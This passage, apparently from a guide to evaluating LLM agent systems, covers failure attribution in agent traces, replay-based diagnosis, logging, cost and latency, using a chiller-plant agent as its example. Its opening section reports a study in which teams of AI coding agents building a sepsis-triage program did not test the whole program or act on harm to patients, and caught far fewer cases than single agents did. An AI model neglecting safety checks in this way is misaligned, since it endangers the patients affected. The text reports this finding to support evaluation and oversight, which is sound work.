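Some failures are hard to attribute to any agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work into eight modules. All of them ran on the same Claude model.

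The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. In a test set of 100 patients, meeting the safety goal required treating 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating those 27 would already bring the average to $1,445.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

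Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did, but after controlling for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

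This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Changing the team provided stronger evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to alter anyone's module, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only partly.

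The explanation may not apply to other tasks or models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

MAST has no failure mode for this problem. A coder that builds its module correctly and leaves the rest alone has followed its role. The closest label, missing or incomplete verification, identifies the missing check but not the reason it was missed. If the chiller plant split its agent into separate agents for reading sensors, searching records and drafting work orders, it should make one of them responsible for the final work order, including whether it names the right machine.

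### Frequency, harm and changing models

None of these taxonomies shows how often failures happen in working systems. The MAST percentages come from benchmark tasks, and Li and colleagues warn that their shares do not estimate prevalence, because bug reports are not a random sample. To learn how often its agent skips the maintenance history, the plant has to label a random sample of its own runs, including successful ones.

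Successful runs often contain errors too. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, and persistent wrong framing appeared in 8% and 60%. Part of the gap in wrong framing follows from its definition, since a group that never abandons a wrong view of the question will usually answer it wrongly.

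Comparing how often a failure mode occurs in failed and successful runs requires enough runs. Cemri and colleagues describe information withholding as critical because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs, but their percentages correspond to one of 20 failed runs in ChatDev and one of 18 in MetaGPT. They regard verification errors as less serious because successful runs often contain them. With newer models, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification much more often in failed runs than in successful ones (66% versus 14% with Gemini 3 Flash, and 94% versus 50% with GPT-OSS-120B).

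Even a mode that strongly predicts failure says nothing about the damage, so evaluators need to record severity separately.

The categories also become outdated as models and agent designs change. In ChatDev, conversation resets occurred in 50 of 100 traces with the small model CodeLlama-7B but in only two with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *MAESTRO* (2026) likewise found that different models fail in characteristically different ways. New arrangements of agents can make old modes irrelevant and introduce new ones. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, the most common MAST mode, doesn't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private record, but agents can fail to discover that another agent could have helped.

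The number of reported failures also depends on the judge. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 1,828 traces. Two people audited 45 of them and found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of the 21 were found by both people. If a plant replaces its judge, the number of reported failures may therefore rise or fall even if the agent hasn't changed. To compare this year's failures with last year's, the plant should have the new judge relabel a sample of last year's traces.

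## Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding the agent, component or step that caused a failed run. An engineer may know that an agent tends to skip checks or misuse tools and still not know which step of a particular run to repair. Finding that step is difficult because it can look normal even when its consequences are visibly wrong.

Suppose the chiller agent takes nine steps to find out why chiller 2 is losing efficiency:

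1. It lists the plant's temperature sensors.
2. It chooses the condenser sensor of chiller 3 by mistake.
3. It fetches six weeks of readings from that sensor.
4. It compares the refrigerant with the cooling water and finds no change.
5. It rules out dirty tubes.
6. It opens the maintenance history.
7. It requests power readings, and the database times out.
8. It repeats the request and gets the readings.
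9. It drafts a work order to top up the refrigerant, although the tubes of chiller 2 need cleaning.

Step 2 caused the damage that appears at step 9. That step produced no error message because the sensor exists and returned complete readings. The first visible error, a timeout at step 7, did no harm.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in a company's data for early 2024, and gave the wrong region. The error occurred at step 2, when a web-browsing agent retrieved a file with the wrong date, but it only became apparent from evidence at step 11. One model incorrectly attributed the failure to a code error at step 6.

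### The earliest correction that saves the run

Researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success:

decisive step = smallest t for which correcting step t alone, then letting the agent continue, makes the run succeed

Several steps in a run can meet this condition. An engineer could also fix the chiller run at step 9 by replacing the work order, but the agent might choose the wrong sensor again next time.

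The definition must limit what counts as a correction. A note at step 1 naming the right sensor would make the run succeed, even though the agent made no mistake at that step. Zhang and colleagues therefore tell the model that proposes corrections to repair only the local error, without revealing the solution.

Annotators who only read a trace have to guess what a correction would have changed. Bi and colleagues object that these annotators typically label the first potential mistake, although capable agents often repair early mistakes themselves. This is a problem with the labels more than with the definition, because correcting a mistake the agent had already repaired wouldn't make the run succeed.

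### Searching a trace without rerunning it

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace judging | Task and full trace | A model reads everything at once | One agent and step |
| Step-by-step judging | Task and trace so far | A model checks each step in turn | The first step it considers wrong |
| Binary search | Task and a section of the trace | A model picks the half with the error, then halves it again | One step |
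| Constraint checking | Task, trace and expected behaviour | A model writes rules, and code or a model checks them | Violations and a suspected step |
| Comparison with successful runs | Failed trace and earlier successes | A program scores how far each step departs from the successes | A ranking of steps |

A judge that reads the whole trace can reconsider an early step in light of later ones, but it may have to find one wrong sensor reading in a very long record. Huo and colleagues note that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) therefore gives the judge tools for searching the record. A step-by-step judge reads less at a time, but it assesses each step before seeing the consequences.

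Binary search needs only about seven questions for a run of 100 steps, but one wrong answer permanently excludes the true cause. In the chiller run, the timeout and the wrong work order both occur in the second half, which could lead the judge to choose that half.

AgentRx checks steps against generated constraints. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how a tool of this kind works. A language model writes assertions about what must exist, what must happen first and how values must relate. For the chiller agent, these could require that readings exist, that the agent fetch them before making a diagnosis, and that the sensor belong to the machine in the question. The last assertion would fail at step 2. The tool then ranks steps by how many assertions they violate and how early they come, since an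 early error can affect more of the run.

This works only if the model generates the relevant assertion. Some conditions, such as whether an action fits the agent's stated purpose, are also hard to express in code, so Bi and colleagues have a language model check them. Their tool keeps every violation as a candidate and then selects the one whose consequences best explain the outcome.

Comparing a failed run with successful ones doesn't require a list of rules. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains its method, OAT, on 103 successful runs and looks for departures from them. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores steps in a similar way and passes the suspicious ones to a language model. But an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong, and these methods may miss a request for the wrong chiller's readings, because a request for chiller 3's looks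 almost the same as one for chiller 2's.

### From Who&When to the results of 2026

The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from a handcrafted team and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130.

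Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on whole traces without giving it the correct answers to the tasks. It named the right agent in 51.11% of the algorithm-generated runs and 50.00% of the handcrafted ones, but found the right step in 38.83% and 18.97%, respectively. Naming the agent is easier because a run has only about four to six agents on average. In a plant with a single agent, naming the agent doesn't help.

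Two methods from October 2026 do better by using the internal numbers that an open model computes as it reads a trace. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on these numbers, using runs with labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, which trains without step labels. Because most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, SOAP learns the common patterns and gives high scores to steps that fit them poorly.

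A high score alone would often point to a late step, because by then the agent is working from bad information. SOAP therefore adds evidence from later steps:

final score = own score + γ × weighted average score of later steps

The weights estimate how strongly each later step draws on the earlier one, based on the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier text. The constant γ sets how much the later steps' scores count. Suppose step 2 of the chiller run scores 0.5 and the later steps that draw on it average 0.8. With γ = 0.6, step 2's score becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.98. This is higher than the score of step 9, which stays at 0.9 because no steps follow it.

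The table shows how often each method found the labelled step in Who&When.

| Method and model | Algorithm-generated | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.40% | 5.75% |
| Whole trace, GPT-4o | 14.81% | 6.90% |
| Whole trace, Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.83% | 18.97% |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.99% | 18.97% |
| OAT, Qwen3.5-9B | 16.72% | 10.11% |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 45.43% | 33.33% |
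| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.62% | 34.48% |

The figures come from three studies with slightly different test sets, so SOAP's small lead over ReCast means little. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of each subset, which leaves 29 handcrafted runs, so each run changes accuracy on that subset by 3.4 percentage points. They also used labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, so a plant would still need a few labelled runs. Evidence from later steps raised SOAP's accuracy by more than eight points on the algorithm-generated runs but by about one point on the handcrafted ones.

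In tests that used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, Bi and colleagues report results ranging from 25.40% to 77.78% on the algorithm-generated runs and at most 34.48% on the handcrafted runs.

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor, does not rely on annotators. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects a fault and records what follows, so the step where the failure began is known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs. ReCast with Qwen3.5-27B found the right step in 91.42% of 1,251 text-only test runs. GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 63.58% when judging step by step and 33.33% when reading the whole trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs from its own test because attribution on them is nearly saturated.

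A plant shouldn't expect 91%, since ReCast had trained on other runs from the same benchmark and could learn what the injected faults look like. The decisive step is also easier to guess in the Who&When Pro test runs, where a random choice is right 25.69% of the time. When Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on a different dataset and tested it on Who&When, it found less than half of the decisive steps. That is probably closer to what a plant would see with a new agent whose failures arise naturally.

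### Changing a step and running the agent again

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to correct it and see whether the agent then succeeds. AgenTracer uses this test to label failed runs automatically. A language model given the correct answer proposes a correction to the first step, and the agent continues from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the next step, and the first correction that works marks the decisive step. AgenTracer also corrupts steps in successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail. Zhang and colleagues used the resulting set of at least 2,000 runs to train a small model to identify the decisive step from a trace, without replaying the run. DoVer also tests suspected causes by intervening in the run.

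A rerun can succeed by luck, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. AgenTracer's published procedure reruns the agent only once after each correction. If every rerun had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck and the true cause were at step 20, the search would stop at one of the 19 earlier steps 62% of the time.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo, in which the agent continues from the same point after its original action:

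causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

They measured each rate over five reruns. The control matters because the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time when they restarted it at a random step with its original action, even though they had selected 62 failures that recurred on repeated attempts.

In one run, an agent at a simulated online shop compensated a customer for late deliveries but sent an inadequate email. Thirteen models each proposed one correction. Seven rewrote the email at step 43 and raised the success rate from one in five to five in five, a causal repair of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and the rate fell from three in five to zero.

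Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair at 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When GPT-6 Luna was given the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. An engineer should therefore get more than one diagnosis before changing the agent.

Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose. This score correlated only moderately with causal repair (0.43), so a model can agree with most others about where a run went wrong and still propose a poor correction.

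Replay takes a lot of compute. The runs in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps. Correcting each step of such a run once would take up to 66 reruns and about 2,200 more steps, roughly 33 times as many as in the original run. Doing five reruns with the correction and five with the placebo for each step would take ten times as many again.

Replaying only the five most suspicious steps, ten times each, takes 50 reruns instead of 660, but it misses the cause when the right step isn't among the five. On 85 runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the right step first in 35.69% of cases and among its top five in 78.04%.

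### Actions that nobody can replay

A fair replay also has to restore the situation as it was just before the changed step. Canale and Soulis can do this because their shop is a deterministic simulation. Their program repeats every recorded action and checks that each response matches the recorded one byte for byte.

A plant can restore a copy of its database, but it can't restore the condition of a chiller after a wrong shutdown or withdraw an email that a supplier has read. The evaluator can replace tools that have such irreversible effects with simulated ones, or stop the replay when the agent proposes an action and grade the proposal. The replay also needs a copy of the sensor database from the time of the original run, because an agent that now chooses the right sensor will request readings that aren't in the recorded tool responses.

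### When two errors share the blame

Suppose the chiller agent also misread the date of the last tube cleaning at step 6. If either the right sensor or the right date would have been enough for the correct diagnosis, correcting either step would make the run succeed. Under the definition, only step 2 is then decisive, although step 6 also needs repair. If the agent needed both, correcting one step alone wouldn't help, and the run would have no decisive step.

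Datasets tend to exclude runs of this second kind. AgenTracer's search labels a failed run only if a single correction makes it succeed, and *CoEvo-RSI* keeps only runs with a single error. In *ReplayRCA*, five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Joint causes may explain some of these, but the models may also have missed a correction that would have worked.

Testing corrections in pairs is practical only for a shortlist of steps, since a run of 66 steps has 2,145 pairs and a shortlist of five has ten. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible explanations and that benchmarks should allow for this. It also argues that the limitations of existing benchmarks largely explain earlier findings that language models are poor at attribution. That may be partly right, but *ReplayRCA* accepts any correction that works, and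 the best model tested on it still falls well short of repairing every failure.

### What the log has to contain

Huo and colleagues divide the record of each step into the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action actually taken and the resulting observation. They recommend a standard format such as OpenTelemetry, which gives agent traces from different frameworks a common structure. Many providers don't release a model's full reasoning, so the rest of the log has to be complete. For diagnosis and replay, the scaffold should save:

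- the exact input to the model at each step, including any notes or summaries that replaced earlier messages;
- the versions of the model, instructions and tool definitions, with settings such as temperature;
- every tool call with its arguments, its time and the full response, including errors and automatic retries;
- the agent that acted, and the earlier outputs it received;
- a copy of the data at the start of the run, or a way to restore it;
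- every change outside the agent, such as the number of a new work order;
- the final result and the reason the grader rejected it.

If the chiller log contains only the agent's messages, an engineer will see a reasonable diagnosis based on steady temperatures. The engineer can spot the mistake only if the log also includes the sensor list from step 1 and the sensor number the agent requested.

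## Cost, response time and compute limits

A log detailed enough to diagnose a failure also shows how much each run cost and how long it took. An agent that usually gets the diagnosis right can still be too expensive or too slow to use. A plant operator won't pay $50 for a diagnosis that an engineer can make for $30, and a correct answer is of little use if it arrives after the chiller has shut down.

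### What a run costs

A run of the chiller agent can cost the plant money in several ways:

- The model provider charges for input tokens (everything the scaffold sends to the model) and, usually at a higher price, for output tokens (everything the model writes).
- Some tools charge for each call, such as a paid weather service.
- Retries add to both bills, because the plant pays again for every call the agent repeats.
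- The plant needs servers to run the scaffold, store the logs and sometimes run the model itself.
- A supervisor spends time checking the work order. At $60 an hour, three minutes of checking costs $3.

Most of the tokens are input because the scaffold typically resends the whole record at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 10 steps use 55,000 input tokens and 20 steps use 210,000, nearly four times as many.

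In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated factory that mounts wooden blocks on plates. Input accounted for 92–98% of all tokens. A simple order took as few as 44,000 tokens, which would cost less than a cent at cloud prices. In one fault scenario, a coordinating agent kept alternating between assembly and inspection and never tried the other assembly station. Those runs used about two million tokens, or $0.26. A few such loops can account for most of the total bill, so a team needs the average and maximum cost as well as the resource consistency score, which measures only the spread.

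Even $0.26 is small next to the $3 for the supervisor. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots. Teams using the most capable models said running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the experts, such as doctors and senior engineers, who would otherwise do the work.

### Cost per successful task

The price of a run says little until it is combined with the success rate:

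cost per successful task = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

An agent's total cost includes its failed runs. Suppose one chiller agent costs $0.40 per run and succeeds half the time, while another costs $1.00 per run and succeeds 95% of the time. Which one is cheaper depends on what happens after a run fails.

| Situation | $0.40 agent | $1.00 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are detected for free and retried (cost per success) | $0.80 | $1.05 |
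| Each undetected failure costs $20 (average cost per attempt) | $10.40 | $2.00 |
| A person checks every attempt for $2, and failures are retried (cost per success) | $4.80 | $3.16 |

In the first row, the cheap agent needs two runs per success on average, so each success costs $0.40 ÷ 0.5 = $0.80. In the second row, half of its runs cause a $20 loss, so the average cost per run is $0.40 + 0.5 × $20 = $10.40. The cheap agent is the better buy only if an undetected failure costs less than about $1.33 or, when a person checks every attempt, if each check costs less than about $0.27. Few jobs at a plant would meet either condition.

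The calculations with retries assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If an agent always fails on certain cases, retrying would not help, and an engineer would have to handle them.

Some evaluators instead calculate the cost per task solved on every attempt, which is k × the cost of a run ÷ pass^k when each task is run k times. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, calculate both this figure and the cost per successful attempt for 507 business tasks, each attempted 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and solved 47.53% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.37% of attempts but solved only 17.60% of tasks all 20 times. At these rates, Kimi-K3 costs less per successful attempt if its runs cost less than 86% as much as Claude's, but it costs less per task solved every time only if they cost less than 37% as much.

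### Why budgets have to be equal

An agent can improve its score by trying again. If a test can recognise a right answer and the attempts are independent, an agent with success rate p solves a task within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the two chiller agents, assuming that the test is free, that gives:

| Budget per task | $0.40 agent | $1.00 agent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 50% | 0% |
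| $1.00 | 75% | 95% |
| $2.00 | 97% | above 99% |

The cheap agent does better at $0.50 because a single run of the expensive agent costs more than that. If an evaluator gave the cheap agent $2.00 and the expensive one $1.00, the cheap agent would appear more capable, with a success rate of 97% against 95%. A fair comparison gives both the same budget, or shows how each agent's success rate changes as its budget grows.

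This practice goes back largely to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). At the time, developers were reporting record scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, for agents that debugged their code or reflected on their mistakes. The paper compared three of these agents with much simpler strategies. One strategy called the same model up to five times until its code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. Another, called warming, did the same but raised the temperature with each attempt to get more varied answers. A third, called escalation, started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

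Warming, a simple baseline that makes repeated attempts, was about as accurate as the best of the three complex agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Developers had not compared their agents with a simple baseline of known cost, so they credited planning and reflection with gains that repeated attempts could explain. Kapoor and colleagues note that planning and reflection might still help on harder problems.

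They also separate the one-off cost of designing an agent from the cost of each run. In a question-answering test, spending more upfront to find shorter prompts cut the cost per run by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the extra design cost after about 1,350 tasks. A plant that makes 1,000 diagnoses a year would need more than a year to recover a similar outlay, and might have changed models by then.

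Paying for more reasoning doesn't always make an agent more accurate. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at a total cost of about $40,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning effort setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Those models are more than a year old, so the proportion may have changed, but a team can easily check whether extra reasoning helps its own agent before paying for it.

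A budget can also be part of the task. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), tools have prices, and a correct answer counts only if the agent found the required evidence and stayed within budget. The benchmark also tests GPT-5.4 with three budgets for each family of tasks. The tightest budget is too small for the expensive route, so an agent that considers its budget should change its plan. Cutting an agent off when its money runs out wouldn't test whether it adapts in this way.

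### The accuracy–cost frontier in 2026

An agent is on the accuracy–cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other agent in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost can ignore every agent off the frontier. The choice among the remaining agents depends on how much the buyer would pay for each additional success.

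*CRM-Agent-Bench*, the Salesforce benchmark of 555 business tasks, is a good recent example. The table shows results from the first of three rounds for seven of the 13 systems whose cost Banerjee and colleagues could calculate.

| Model | Success rate | Cost of 555 tasks | Cost per success | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.60% | $16.12 | $0.035 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.70% | $191.00 | $0.416 | No |
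| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.26% | $72.41 | $0.161 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.26% | $106.95 | $0.237 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.72% | $4.77 | $0.011 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.04% | $40.62 | $0.096 | No |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.32% | $2.14 | $0.006 | Yes |

A single round can't reliably separate the top eight systems, from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna, by success rate, but their costs differ by a factor of 40. A company choosing among them can therefore distinguish them much more clearly by cost than by success rate.

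GPT-4.1 Nano has the lowest cost per success but fails more than a third of the tasks. Switching from GPT-5.6 Luna to Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $11.35 more and solves 16 more tasks, or about $0.71 per additional success, which is worth paying if a failure costs more than that. The most expensive model was rarely the best buy in the 2025 study either, as it was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

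These costs include only the tested agent's tokens. Banerjee and colleagues ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated input, so a real bill could be lower. They also use an introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash that runs until the end of 2026. Even at twice that price, the model would stay on the frontier, since no other system in this round succeeded more often.

Prices can change faster than a benchmark can be rerun. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% between its release and the 2025 study. An evaluator should therefore publish token counts as well, so that readers can recalculate the cost. Token counts alone can mislead, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) shows for seven models on general tasks:

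| Model | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Time per run | Solved in all three runs | Cost per task solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 114,000 | $0.63 | 189 s | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 142,000 | $0.47 | 86 s | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 183,000 | $0.54 | 137 s | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 89,000 | $0.11 | 53 s | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 227,000 | $0.51 | 86 s | 55.9% | $2.74 |
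| Gemini 3 Flash | 82,000 | $0.05 | 67 s | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 237,000 | $0.07 | 204 s | 42.2% | $0.50 |

DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 at a ninth of the cost, but it was the slowest of the seven models. Gemini 3 Flash looks cheapest in the last column, but that measure leaves out the cost of tasks a model doesn't solve reliably, which make up more than half of the tasks for Gemini 3 Flash.

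### How long a run takes

Response time is the time from the engineer's question to a usable answer. It includes the time the model takes to read and write, the time the tools take, any queueing for either, and any wait for a person's approval. The times of consecutive steps add up, but when the agent makes several calls at once, it waits for the slowest.

An evaluator should include approval time in the total response time but also report it separately. If the chiller agent drafts a work order in one minute and the supervisor approves it 20 minutes later, a faster model would hardly shorten the total.

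The mean run time doesn't show how long the occasional slow run takes. Suppose 90 of 100 runs take 40 seconds and the other ten take five minutes because a call stalled. The mean is 66 seconds, although no run took close to that time. The median, the time within which half the runs finish, is 40 seconds. The 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of runs finish, is five minutes. An engineer needs the median to know how long a typical run takes and the 95th percentile to know how long a slow one might take.

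Runs with more sequential calls are more likely to hit a delay. If each of ten calls has a 1% chance of a delay and the delays are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The 95th percentile of total run time then falls among the delayed runs, even though 99% of calls are on time. The same is true for any run of six or more calls. In practice, delays often cluster when a provider is busy, so fewer runs may be delayed, but those that are may have several delays.

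Published times often cover only part of the wait. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, report the mean time spent on model calls. Inkling Small averaged 6.66 seconds and Muse Glimmer 30B averaged 84.96, though their success rates were similar, at 79.64% and 78.74%. The researchers caution that their figures don't separate the model's speed from the load on the provider. The 2025 leaderboard study reports no latency comparison, because running hundreds of tests in parallel triggered rate limits that an ordinary user wouldn't meet. A plant has to measure its own agent under the load it expects in order to learn how long its engineers will wait.

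### Counting timeouts

A run that reaches its time limit without an answer should count as a failure. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 80 succeed, 10 give a wrong answer and 10 reach a 20-minute limit. Leaving out the timeouts raises the success rate from 80% to 89%. It also makes the agent look faster, because the timeouts are the 10 slowest runs. With them included, the evaluator can say only that the 95th-percentile response time is at least 20 minutes.

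Banerjee and colleagues stop a task after 1,200 seconds and count it as a failure if a person confirms that the agent was making no progress. They exclude failures of the test infrastructure, which is fair when comparing models. A plant should count both kinds of failure, since either one leaves the engineer without a diagnosis.

It also matters which runs an average covers. Köhle and colleagues report a mean time of 1,050 seconds for the looping factory scenario, where only two of ten runs succeeded. They describe their means as averages over successful runs, but they also attribute this figure to the runs that timed out, so a reader can't tell how long a successful run took.

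### How quickly an agent has to answer

Most agents in use don't have to be fast. Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people building agents. Of the 53 who answered the question about response time for a deployed system, 66% said the system was allowed to take minutes or longer, and 17% had set no explicit limit.

The interviews suggest why teams could accept slow responses. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the agent could work in the background, and some teams ran batches hourly or overnight. One agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, and another helps software engineers sort incidents. The teams said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than people.

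Only five of the 20 needed real-time responses. These included voice agents, whose main obstacle was delay because they have to keep up with a conversation. Of the four teams with an explicit limit on response time, three had trained a model for their task, and the other combined a commercial model with techniques such as caching, which stores results for reuse.

The 66% comes from 53 answers, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 53% to 79%. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' own networks. The study covers agents that reached production or a pilot, and jobs for which agents are too slow would rarely get that far. The 66% therefore doesn't represent all the jobs that companies would like to give agents.

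The chiller agent fits the common pattern, because deposits build up over weeks and a diagnosis can wait a few minutes. Controlling the chiller is different. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its control logic and commands equipment, and it must finish each cycle within a deadline that depends on the machine.

For the simplest order in the simulated factory, the coordinated agents made 18 tool calls in an average of 71 seconds, or about one every four seconds. A PLC that has to finish each pass within 10 milliseconds would complete about 400 passes between one call and the next. It would make 8.64 million passes a day, and if it finished 99% of them on time, it would still miss 86,400 deadlines, so its longest possible delay matters far more than its median.

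Köhle and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agents call ready-made skills, such as moving a plate or inserting a block. In a real factory, the machine's own controller would carry out the movement. They also suggest taking the agent out of live operation. It would write a production program, test it in simulation and pass it to an engineer for approval. The machine would then run the program without waiting for a model.

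"Real-time" can mean a reply within a second in a conversation or a command within milliseconds in a control loop. In their review of industrial agents, Henkel and colleagues use the term for any ability to react under tight time limits. They say researchers have yet to establish whether these systems can meet hard deadlines, where a late response counts as a failure. A useful claim about response time includes the deadline, the events that start and end the timing, the share of responses that meet the deadline, the load and hardware in the test, and what the system does when it is late. For example, a developer could claim that the agent produces a draft work order within two minutes of an alarm in 95% of cases, with five alarms at once, and alerts an engineer if it misses the deadline.

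### Running the model on site

Some plants can't send their operating data to a cloud provider, and others have connections too unreliable to depend on one. Both need a model whose weights they can download and run themselves. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models. Their reasons included rules against sharing sensitive data and the cost of commercial models, which would have been too high for very large workloads. One team trained a model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on GPUs that the company already owned.

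Memory is the first limit. A model with 30.7 billion parameters, such as the Gemma 4 model in the simulated factory, needs about 61 GB at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter. Köhle and colleagues used a quantised version, which stores most parameters with fewer bits and takes up 20 GB. The record of each run also takes up memory while the model works. Quantisation can change a model's answers, so a plant should test the exact version it will run rather than rely on scores for the original.

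In one study of factory control, the agents ran on a single workstation GPU to keep network delays and varying data-centre load out of the measurements. A single agent controlling the whole factory averaged 163 seconds and 312,000 tokens per order. A team with one agent per machine and no coordinator averaged fewer tokens, 222,000, but took 353 seconds, partly because its agents had to queue for the same GPU. Both setups solved 93% of the runs.

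Such queues would matter most when several machines fail together. If ten alarms arrive at once and the computer handles one 163-second run at a time, the last diagnosis arrives about 27 minutes later. The plant could buy more hardware, use a smaller model or process the most urgent alarms first.

The cost of a self-hosted model is harder to calculate because there is no per-token charge. Banerjee and colleagues give no cost for their three self-hosted models and warn that this doesn't make them free. *Mint-Agent* (2026) instead estimates what a cloud provider would charge for the same number of tokens, using the prices of the models from which its developers built their own. On one set of finance tasks, the larger Mint model succeeded on 60.49% at $0.213 per task, compared with 56.79% at $0.959 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developers' own results.

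The plant's actual cost per diagnosis depends mainly on how much it uses the machine. If hardware, electricity and upkeep come to $6,000 a year, each diagnosis costs $6 at 1,000 a year and $0.12 at 50,000. A plant with few faults may therefore pay more per diagnosis for a local model than for the best cloud model, and would choose the local one only if its data or connection ruled out the cloud.

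A workstation GPU also provides more computing power than a factory floor usually has. Köhle and colleagues leave open whether smaller quantised models could work reliably on industrial edge devices, the compact computers installed close to machines. A plant could test this by running its past chiller cases on the device it intends to buy, with the network disconnected and as many simultaneous alarms as it expects on its worst day.

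## Which data the agent and its evaluators can obtain

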